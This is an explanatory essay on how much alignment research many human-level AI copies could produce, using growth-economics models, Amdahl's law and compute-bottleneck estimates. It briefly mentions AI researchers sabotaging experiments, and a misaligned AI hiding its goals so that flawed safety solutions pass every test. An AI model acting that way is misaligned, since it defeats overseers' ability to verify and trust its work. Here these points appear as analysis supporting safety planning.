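# Returns to scientific labor and the output of automated alignment research

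## Why the number of researchers is not the amount of progress

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Researchers train models in new ways and test how they behave, look for signs of deception, and study how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the field into *empirical* and *conceptual* research. Empirical research is work that experiments can test, and it looks much like ordinary science. Conceptual research concerns what to measure, which framework is right and what the results imply, and people check it mainly by thinking hard about it.

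AI systems can now do some of this work. Instead of building the most capable system it knows how to build, a laboratory could keep its AI near the ability of human experts and run thousands of copies to work on alignment. *Copies* are instances of one trained model running at the same time with the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The deliberate limit on ability is called a *human-level cap*. It does not limit the number of copies or, by itself, how fast they work.

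Carlsmith argues that building safe AI researchers first is less demanding for people than directly building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A team that knew how to build a safe superintelligence could also build a safe AI researcher at the level of top experts, so building the researcher is no harder. It is probably much easier, and the AI researchers could then help with the rest. This works only if the AI researchers do honest work, since having many that sabotaged their own experiments would be worse than having none. Preventing sabotage is a separate problem, and a laboratory that had solved it would still not know how much faster its research would go.

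The question has become practical because the heads of the largest AI companies now talk openly about *pacing*, or slowing AI development on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slowing down enough to steer safely, though he considers a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not say where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

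Neither company has proposed a human-level cap. The closest proposal is Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo described the scenario's central pause, in which development halts in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts while the number of AIs keeps doubling once or twice a year.

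In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland (2026) thinks such a pause would have to last many years, even allowing for AI help with the safety research. Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, and Lifland estimates from his modeling that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Someone who expects a shorter slowdown to be enough may think the problem is easier, or that AI researchers will get a great deal done in the time.

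### A workforce estimate from 2023

The automated workforce could be large. In 2023 an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, roughly estimated its size. The estimate's hardware figures are long out of date, but its method is still a common way to think about the question.

The estimate starts from a cautious group of developers some months ahead of its rivals. When further progress would become too dangerous, the group stops and spends its lead on alignment research. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) discusses a current version of this idea, called "burning the lead", with leads of two and six months as examples. The question is how much research the group can do in one month.

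The analyst imagined a model that had taken a year to train on a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of early 2023. After training, the same chips could run copies of the model, and together the copies would produce about 23 million tokens a second (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). The analyst then supposed that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. A single stream of text runs at only about 50 tokens a second, so the analyst had ten streams work side by side as one "researcher", each supplying 10 of the 100 tokens. Such a researcher uses 500 tokens a second and does five seconds of human work in every second. It also works around the clock, where a person works about eight hours in twenty-four. That gives:

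- researchers: 23,000,000 ÷ (10 × 50) = 46,000
- months of work per calendar month: (50 ÷ 10) × (24 ÷ 8) = 15

The analyst's published answer was that each month of lead provides the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months. The 15 months are right, but the number of researchers is too low by a factor of three. The error seems to come from dividing by the wrong speed. The copies do 230,000 seconds of research every second, and the analyst divided this by 15, a speed that includes a threefold bonus for working around the clock. The 230,000 does not include that bonus, so it should be divided by 5, the speed without the bonus, which gives 46,000 researchers. Each month of lead therefore provides 690,000 months of human research, not the 225,000 that the published figures imply.

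The inputs are uncertain by much more than a factor of three. The analyst admitted more or less making up the figure of 100 tokens per second of research. If a second of research takes 1,000 tokens, the workforce shrinks to 4,600. If the developers instead train a model with a thousand times the computing power in four months, the analyst's scaling gives about a hundred times as many copies, or 4.6 million researchers. The count can therefore vary by a factor of a thousand, and it doesn't measure what the researchers would accomplish.

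### What the copies would do all day

Everything in that calculation measures work put in. Treating it as progress means assuming that the last researcher-month adds as much as the first.

Some claims about automated research come close to treating the number of researchers as the amount of progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose, run and analyze alignment experiments, which they call automated alignment researchers (AARs). They wrote that thousands of AARs working in parallel could in principle "compress months of human research into hours".

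On paper, the claim leaves room for inefficiency. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. A thousand AARs working at human pace would need half an hour if the work were split perfectly among them. If they took five hours, nine-tenths of their effort could be wasted and the claim would still hold.

But this holds only for *parallel work*, which researchers can split among themselves and do at the same time. More researchers cannot shorten *serial time*, the time taken by steps that must follow one another. Each training run in Wen and colleagues' setup took up to two hours, so ten runs, each designed using the results of the one before, could take twenty hours for the runs alone, whether the project had one AAR or a thousand. People disagree about how much of alignment research is serial in this way.

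Even parallel work is wasted if the copies all do the same thing. Suppose a problem has 100 promising approaches and each AAR picks one independently. If every approach is equally likely to be picked, 100 AARs will try about 63 of them, and 1,000 will try practically all. But copies of one model are likely to favor the same approaches. Suppose 90% of picks go to the same five approaches and the rest are spread evenly over the other 95. Then 100 AARs will try only 14 or 15 approaches, and 1,000 will try about 67, with about 900 of the 1,000 working on the same five.

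Those numbers are invented, but a similar problem occurred in Wen and colleagues' trial. AARs that chose their own directions soon converged on a few, and giving each a different starting point largely prevented this. Some repetition is useful because scientists catch errors by rerunning experiments, but a copy with the same weights may repeat the error.

### Number, speed and quality

Carlsmith calls human researchers "slow, and scarce, and (relative to advanced AIs) dumb". A laboratory can address these problems separately, by using faster researchers, more researchers or better ones, but a count of researcher-months does not show which it has done.

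The 2023 workforce of 46,000 researchers at fifteen times human pace does 690,000 researcher-months of work each month, the same as 690,000 researchers at ordinary human pace. Either workforce could check a million model outputs. But the fast researchers have an advantage on an idea that would take one person five years to work out, because one of them could do it in four months, and it is not obvious how a researcher at human pace could use the help of the others to finish sooner than five years. Thinking faster does not shorten a training run, however, because its length depends on the chips.

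Kokotajlo's guess about Plan A depends on both the number of researchers and their speed. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people would solve it in a few years. Three years of that work comes to 300 billion researcher-years, a total so large that he is probably not simply adding them up. At that speed, each AI researcher would do three centuries' worth of thinking in three years. Much of his guess may rest on this, with the billion researchers adding far less than their number suggests.

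Researchers' quality is harder to include in such calculations. A better scientist may see at once that an experiment cannot work, or ask a question that would not have occurred to a thousand weaker colleagues. Capping AIs at human level gives up quality beyond that of the best people, because more capable systems are also more dangerous. In the plan Alexander describes, developers instead accept more danger and use AIs on the brink of superintelligence for alignment research. The progress lost to a cap therefore depends on how far the number and speed of AI researchers can make up for lower quality.

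### Papers, results and solved problems

Research output is no easier to define than research labor. Papers are the simplest output to count, but AI copies could produce any number of them. A result is a finding that holds up, such as a method that outperforms its rivals on a fair test or an experiment that shows a popular technique failing. Solving a problem takes more than a result, because it must let people do something they could not do before, such as train a very capable system and have good reason to trust it.

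Researchers may produce many genuine results on a benchmark without solving the problem it stands for. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their AARs' best-scoring methods with a production model, it made no measurable difference, though they suspect that their own setup was partly to blame.

Solutions are also hard to recognize. Carlsmith notes that people in the field disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, and the disagreement is likely to cause the most trouble in conceptual work, where no experiment can settle it. Kokotajlo adds that a capable AI with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, in which case a failed solution would pass every test. A huge workforce could produce many solutions that only appear to work.

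Carlsmith allows that no amount of expert-level research may be enough to make superintelligence safe, in which case a larger workforce could at best help people find that out. If some amount would be enough, the outcome depends on the pace of the research, because a laboratory can still fail by running out of time, money or computing power before it has done that much.

The pace of progress depends on the *returns to research labor*, which is how much research output rises as research work increases. These returns can differ depending on how output is measured. Ten times as many researchers might write ten times as many papers but solve hardly any more problems. A convenient unit for overall progress is the *baseline year*. A workforce achieves twenty baseline years when it makes the progress that the original workforce would have needed twenty years to make.

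Suppose the original field has 1,000 people and gets one month of work from the 2023 workforce, whose AI researchers are exactly as good as the human ones. If every researcher-month counts the same, the 690,000 researcher-months are worth 690 months of the original field's work, or more than 57 years. If the other 45,000 AI researchers only repeat what the first 1,000 do, the month is worth just 15 months of that work, which come from speed and long hours. Even that lower figure assumes that experiments run fast enough to keep up with the researchers.

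## The standard economic model of research output

Whether a month of the 2023 workforce is worth 57 years of progress or 15 months depends on how much the extra researchers add. Economists who study growth have a formula that expresses this as a number, which can also lie between the two extremes:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of knowledge or technology in a field, and its growth rate is its percentage increase per year. S is the number of researchers. The constant α (alpha) sets the overall pace.

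The *crowding exponent*, λ (lambda), determines how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. At 0.5 it raises the growth rate by 41%, and at 0 it makes no difference. The formula gives the 57 years at λ = 1 and the 15 months at λ = 0, if working faster counts as having more time.

The *difficulty exponent*, β (beta), determines how quickly progress gets harder as a field's knowledge grows. At β = 1, once a field has doubled its knowledge, the same researchers produce half the growth rate. At β = 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate.

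### Where the formula comes from

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which growth comes from people looking for new ideas. Ideas differ from other goods because any number of people can use one at the same time. A company that builds a second factory needs new machines and workers, but it can use the same design. Romer assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to research effort, which means λ = 1 and β = 0 in the notation above. A fixed number of researchers would then keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling their number would permanently double that rate.

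Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction did not fit the record of the industrialized economies, which had devoted more and more resources to research while their growth rates stayed roughly constant. Jones kept most of Romer's model but let progress become harder as knowledge accumulates. A fixed workforce then makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Steady growth needs a growing workforce, so the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows.

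Earlier discoveries can make research easier or harder. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) describes both possibilities. Researchers may stand on the shoulders of those who came before, or they may be fishing in a pond from which others have already taken the easiest fish. The exponent β gives the net effect. Suppose β is 0.5 and a field at level 100 adds 10 points a year. At level 400, the same researchers will add 20 points a year. Earlier discoveries have made them more productive, but the field's growth rate has fallen from 10% to 5% a year. If β is above 1, the number of points they add each year also falls as the level rises.

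### Why the two exponents are easy to confuse

To estimate what a thousand copies could do this year, a laboratory needs λ, which describes how output depends on the number of researchers working at the same time. It also needs β, which describes how earlier progress affects later research, to predict whether the tenth year of work will achieve as much as this one.

The effects of λ and β are hard to separate in historical data. Research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers, falls as the workforce grows if λ is below 1, and falls as knowledge grows if β is above 0. The workforce and knowledge have usually grown together. If a field has ten times as many researchers as it had fifty years ago and is progressing at the same rate, each researcher now contributes a tenth as much. That could be because researchers duplicate one another's work or because the easy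 discoveries have already been made.

Steady growth does reveal the ratio of the two exponents. The growth rate stays constant when the boost from extra researchers cancels the added difficulty, which happens when λ times the workforce's growth rate equals β times knowledge's growth rate. Suppose a field's workforce grows 4% a year and its knowledge grows 2%. Then λ/β is 0.5, and the data fit λ = 1 with β = 2 as well as they fit λ = 0.5 with β = 1.

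Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, propose measuring the ratio for AI research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. To get the exponents separately, economists often assume a value for λ and work out β from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, adopt existing estimates of this kind for the whole economy, in which the historical data imply β = 3.1 if λ = 1 and β = 2.4 if λ = ¾.

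An economist can forecast steady growth from the ratio of the exponents alone. The ratio is not enough for a laboratory about to multiply its workforce by a thousand, because the two pairs of exponents that fit the 4% example give very different answers for an increase that large.

### Baseline years

To see how different, it helps to rewrite the formula. The growth rate of A is its rate of change divided by A, so

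rate of change of A = α × S^λ × A^(1−β)

Multiplying both sides by β × A^(β−1) removes A from the right. By the chain rule of calculus, the left side becomes the rate of change of A^β:

rate of change of A^β = α × β × S^λ

The quantity A^β grows at a rate that depends on how many researchers are at work, not on how far the field has come. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same step in a model of AI research and describes A^β as growing with cumulative research, net of duplication.

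Suppose the original workforce stays the same size and moves the counter forward by one unit a year. A workforce N times as large moves it N^λ units a year, and in T years it covers N^λ × T units. The original workforce would have needed N^λ × T years to get there. In other words, N times the researchers working for T years achieve N^λ × T baseline years. The value of β makes no difference, because both workforces face the same difficulties at the same points along the road. (If β is 0, the counter is the logarithm of A, and the result is the same.)

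The middle column below shows what a workforce a thousand times larger achieves in one year. The last column compares that with the progress of a field that would have been growing anyway.

| λ | Baseline years, if the original workforce is constant | Years of a field growing 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 26.5 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 14.3 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 10.2 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 6.5 |

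The two pairs of exponents, with λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, fitted the same history equally well, but they now give results that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

In this calculation, baseline years grow in proportion to a project's length but less than in proportion to its number of researchers. At λ = 0.5, doubling the length doubles the baseline years, while doubling the staff adds only 41%. Increasing the pace tenfold requires 100 times as many researchers at λ = 0.5 and more than 2,000 times as many at λ = 0.3.

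Speed should therefore be treated separately from the number of researchers. The 2023 workforce had 46 times as many researchers as the imaginary field of 1,000, and each worked at fifteen times human pace. If everything they do speeds up equally, including their experiments, they do fifteen months of work in each calendar month. At λ = 0.5, they achieve 15 × √46, or about 102 months of the original field's progress, in that month. Counting them instead as 690 times as many researchers at ordinary pace gives √690, or about 26 months. The true figure could be anywhere between these two, depending on how much of the work has to wait for experiments.

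The last column of the table needs more explanation. Research fields seldom stay the same size, and a field that would have grown anyway would have covered the same ground sooner. If its workforce grows at a continuous rate g, then Y years of a constant field are equivalent to

ln(1 + λgY) ÷ (λg)

years of the growing one. At λ = 0.5 and 20% growth, 32 years shrink to about 14. (Adding 20% once a year instead of continuously gives 14.9.)

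The range also shrinks. Against a constant field, λ = 1 gives 126 times as much progress as λ = 0.3, but against the growing field it gives only about four times as much. This is partly because the growing field is a very demanding comparison. After growing 20% a year for 26.5 years, it is 200 times its original size and well on the way to a thousandfold workforce. Anyone who promises "decades of alignment progress" therefore has to say how large a field would have taken decades to make that progress.

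### How far the years take a field

Baseline years leave open how much better the field is at the end, and this is where β matters. If a field starts with a growth rate of r, then after Y baseline years its level has multiplied by

(1 + β × r × Y)^(1/β)

A field that is now improving by 10% a year and gets 32 baseline years of work ends at about 10.5 times its starting level if β is ¼, 4.2 times if β is 1, and 2.2 times if β is 3. These values of β are roughly those that Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, cites for semiconductors, individual firms and the whole economy, respectively. With ten times as many baseline years, the field reaches 33 times its starting level if β is 1, but only 4.6 times if β is 3, which is roughly double its level after 32 baseline years.

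Nobody can do this last calculation properly for alignment, because A has no agreed unit. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip, but they have no comparable measure of how well people understand deception in language models. The choice of scale also changes β. If one researcher's scores for a field are the square of another's, the first researcher will find a β half as large. Tadepalli notes that the level of AI technology has no natural units either.

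Baseline years avoid this problem because changing the scale doesn't change λ, so they are a reasonable unit for alignment research. But a laboratory can't tell from them whether it will succeed. Thirty-two years of progress would be plenty if the existing field were twenty years from a solution, but far too little if it were two hundred years away.

### When AI improves its own researchers

All of this assumes that the laboratory chooses the number of researchers. Much of the recent economics of AI instead concerns cases where progress itself enlarges the research workforce.

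In the simplest version, A is the efficiency of AI software, and every doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For example, if λ = 0.6, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7% when β = 0.5 and lowers it by about 7% when β = 0.7.

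This is why researchers who study AI improving itself focus so much on the ratio. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call it the returns to research effort in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that, with full automation and no other obstacles, such values would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

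The real loop has more links, because more efficient algorithms have to produce more capable AI, and more capable AI has to add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply λ/β by the strength of each of these links, and progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1. They estimate that it is not yet above 1. By their calibration, crossing that threshold would require each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they say it has been rising.

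Progress in other fields might still help a field whose own ratio is too low. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy where research in one sector makes researchers in other sectors more productive, and where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not prevent this, provided that automation advanced fast enough.

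In a laboratory doing alignment research under a human-level cap, however, better alignment methods may make the copies more trustworthy but don't make them more numerous. The laboratory also can't use advances in AI to raise each copy's research ability above the cap. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that under a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while capabilities did not. Estimates of λ/β are therefore of little use for predicting how much such a laboratory would get done. That prediction requires λ by itself, which is harder to measure.

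The cap still allows a smaller loop, because the laboratory can make its copies cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that, on the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would allow 25 times as many copies each year with no gain in ability, which would multiply the pace of research by 5 each year at λ = 0.5 and by 2.6 at λ = 0.3. In Plan A's pause, where the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year, the pace would rise by between 41% and 100% a year at λ = 0.5.

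It is unclear whether efficiency research by the copies could keep this going without more chips. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That estimate also counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, and a cap would rule out some of those gains. If there are research tasks that the capped AI cannot do, the people doing them will eventually become the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model, however many copies there are. The methods that make a model cheaper to run also often make a stronger one cheaper to train, so a laboratory that pursued them would make its own cap easier to break.

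### A projection of 300 years in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the formula to estimate how technology as a whole would advance after AI matched the research effort of all human scientists. They set λ at ¾ and β at 2.4. They assume that without AI, the research workforce would grow 4% a year and technology would improve 1.25% a year. With AI, research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years, about ten-millionfold in total. They consider this growth rate conservative because it assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger and that AI does not speed up its own development.

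They find that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the normal rate. Solving the equation directly with the same inputs gives about 33 times and 280 years. The difference hardly matters to their argument, which needs only a century of progress in the decade.

The choice of λ matters less here than one might expect. With λ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the decade still contains about 218 years of progress, and with λ = 0.3 about 117. The value of β does not affect these figures, for the same reason that it dropped out of the baseline years. The figures are this large because research effort grows ten-millionfold, so they do not apply to a laboratory with only a thousand times its original workforce.

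MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but doubt that they would slow it enough to prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade. One of their reasons is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as they do now. This is a fair point about technology as a whole, but if alignment turned out to be one of the slow fields, fast progress in mathematics would not make up for it.

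MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss an objection from the economist Phil Trammell, that the formula assumes λ stays the same however large the workforce becomes. The pace of progress might instead rise with the logarithm of the number of researchers, with a small increase in today's workforce helping exactly as much as it would at λ = ¾. Leaving aside the growing difficulty of research, ten million times as many researchers would then raise the pace about 13-fold, compared with 178,000-fold under the standard formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this version, a century of progress in a decade no longer clearly follows.

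If the workforce grows a thousandfold, the standard formula predicts research at 178 times the original pace, while the logarithmic formula predicts about 6 times. But if a field hires only 10% more researchers, the formulas predict speedups of 7.4% and 7.1%, a difference too small for any study of ordinary hiring to detect.

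## Limits that extra researchers do not remove

Under both the standard formula and the logarithmic one, enough researchers can make research arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.5, for example, a field could do a century's work in a day by multiplying its workforce by about 1.3 billion. A constant λ doesn't account for the fact that a single training run can take longer than a day, that some steps have to wait for others to finish, that experiments need chips, and that somebody has to check the results.

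### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N processors divide the rest evenly, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Amdahl's law applies to researchers too. Suppose a project would take a small team 100 weeks, and 5 of those weeks are serial time, which extra researchers can't shorten. A workforce a thousand times as large can do the other 95 weeks' work in less than a day, but it still needs the 5 weeks, so it finishes 19.6 times as fast. A workforce a million times as large finishes 20 times as fast. If 20 of the 100 weeks are serial, the thousandfold workforce finishes just under 5 times as fast, and a workforce only 20 times as large gets most of that gain, finishing 4.2 times as fast.

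Small changes in the workforce don't reveal this limit. On the project with 5 serial weeks, a team with 10% more researchers works 9.5% faster, which suggests a λ of about 0.95. With that λ, the standard formula would predict a 700-fold speedup from a thousand times as many researchers, which is about 35 times too high.

Amdahl's law assumes that the researchers want to finish the same project sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law (1988), which assumes that they take on a bigger project instead. If the thousandfold workforce also spends 100 weeks, 5 of them on serial steps, it can do about 950 times as much work as the small team. That suits a laboratory that wants to try one training method on hundreds of models, but it's little use to one that has a two-month lead and needs the answer to each question before it can ask the next.

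Faster thinking shortens a project only by reducing the time spent thinking. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked on model designs for several weeks. About 90% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for chips or training models, so even infinitely fast thinking would have saved only about 10%. More chips would remove the wait for hardware, but a training run is hard to shorten because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Thinking would take up a larger share of the time in theoretical work, since a theorist may think for months without running anything.

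### How much work a field can divide

Amdahl's law treats the serial share of work as fixed, but better tools can reduce it. The economist Trammell, whose objection to a constant λ MacAskill and Moorhouse discussed, includes such tools in a model of research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The full paper is *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

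In the model, a field's effective research is the smaller of two quantities. One is its raw input, such as researchers and chips. The other is what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the field's ability to divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run tests side by side, so the factory could make use of more engineers.

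Suppose, for illustration, that a field can use at most 50 times its present workforce. At λ = 0.5, a fiftyfold workforce makes progress about 7 times as fast. A thousandfold workforce is no faster, although the standard formula predicts a 32-fold speedup. Trammell thinks technological development in the past was usually short of researchers and other inputs, not of ways to divide the work. If so, historical data can't show where this limit is, because research has rarely reached it.

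Trammell is mainly interested in AI that does all the research on improving itself. There are three cases, depending on how quickly the ability to divide work improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research input grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard model's predictions hold.
- If it improves more slowly than the input but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so.
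- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

A laboratory under a human-level cap needs to know how high its ceiling is and how quickly it can raise it. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could bring one large jump, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. After that, raising the ceiling further is itself a research problem, so the current ceiling limits how fast more copies can solve it.

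Hardly anyone has studied how high the ceiling is on progress from adding researchers. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This could show at what size the extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. In the full paper, Trammell also suggests checking which past improvements to NanoGPT depended on others. Researchers could have found independent improvements at the same time, but probably had to find the dependent ones in order.

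Trammell notes that the experiment has to separate the effect of crowding from that of growing difficulty. A larger group gets further in the same period and so reaches harder improvements, which makes its extra members look less useful than they are. Measuring progress in baseline years avoids this problem. If 100 agents reach a certain training efficiency in a day, the experimenters can keep a single agent running until it reaches the same efficiency. If that takes ten days, λ is 0.5 over that range.

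*AutoScientists* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. Its agents formed three teams to improve the training of a small language model, and each experiment was a five-minute run on one chip. From the tenth experiment on, the teams stayed ahead of a single agent that had run the same number of experiments, which suggests that they chose better experiments. But the comparison by design excludes the time the teams saved by running experiments in parallel, so it can't show how progress grows with the number of agents.

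### When experiments run short

A thousand copies with ideas worth testing will soon want more chips than the laboratory has. Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how well one input can replace another. With labor L, computing power for experiments K, and equal weights on the two, it is

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. In the following examples, both inputs start at 1 and K stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L). As labor grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero but 1/K stays at 1, so research effort at most doubles. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches √(K × L), and a thousand times the labor gives about 32 times the effort.

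| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

These figures do not account for duplicated work. If λ is also 0.5, 32 times the effort raises the pace of progress only 5.6 times. But this calculation can count the same loss twice. If σ were 1 and labor grew while computing power stayed fixed, the pace would rise with the square root of the workforce. An economist might then report λ = 0.5 even if no researcher had repeated anyone's work.

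The ceilings rise in proportion to the computing power available for experiments, but the copies need chips too. The 2023 workforce estimate used every chip to run copies, which would have left none for experiments, and at an elasticity of 1 or less the formula then gives no progress. Moving half the chips to experiments would halve the number of copies, which at λ = 0.5 would slow the research by 29% if nothing else held it back.

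### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Companies buy more of an input when it becomes cheaper, and their purchases shift more when it can easily replace the other input. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in the price of computing power relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that chips and researchers can easily replace each other.

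A second version of the estimate counts large experiments instead of raw computing power. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about the largest ones, and the largest models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

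The two versions differ on whether what the companies bought became cheaper relative to wages. In one, they bought raw computing power, which became much cheaper, and they spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace people. In the other, they bought large experiments, which became more expensive, and the share still grew, as it would if the companies couldn't do without them.

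Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. The data for raw computing power are better, but if it were the right measure, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer. Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu estimated research computing from a single ratio, OpenAI's in 2024, when the company spent a third as much on research computing as on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They also assume that companies pay market prices and choose the cheapest mix for research, which is doubtful because some chips come through investment deals and staff receive much of their pay in shares.

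Before these estimates came out, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had argued against borrowing σ from other industries. Economists' estimates for those industries imply that unlimited labor would speed up AI software progress by a factor of between 2 and 100, or five to six if σ is about 0.7, as in American manufacturing. But the industry estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. Over longer periods companies reorganize around whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might do so in weeks. More efficient algorithms also make experiments need less compute, so the number of experiments does not stay fixed.

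Forethought also replies to the version of the bottleneck argument that counts large experiments. Over the ten years before 2025, the number of large experiments the world could run fell, because models grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This rests largely on a judgment that unlimited numbers of AI researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, by stopping bad experiments early, running smaller ones and having better ideas. The SlowCorp comparison, which imagines a company with fewer and slower researchers than today's, rests on a similar intuition. For a laboratory with a thousand times the labor, that range still allows anywhere from 10 to 32 times the research effort.

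In a later note published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham listed the bottlenecks that might stop AI progress from accelerating, including a shortage of experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming.

Capping AI at human level should ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. Large experiments became more expensive because companies kept building larger models. A laboratory that keeps its models at one level of ability does not have to make its experiments bigger every year, so better chips and algorithms let it run more of them. It can also run experiments on the chips that would have trained the next model.

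### What researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labor. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, with extra chips to run the copies. The researchers guessed that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

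Thinking 30 times as fast would make progress 30 times as fast if everything else kept up, so even the highest guess assumes that experiments would lag behind. If the speedup is treated as a simple increase in labor, the guesses imply a λ between 0.10 and 0.44.

The researchers disagreed about the extent to which better thinking could make up for scarce chips. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power. Others expected large gains from designing experiments better, or from noticing, before running anything, that a question was misguided. Small experiments would speed up the most, because most of the time they take goes into writing code. But they can be misleading. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

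The interviewers found these five researchers through their own contacts, and the guesses date from before AI agents could run research projects. The researchers knew from experience that experiments held them up, but they had never worked with 900 times the labor.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

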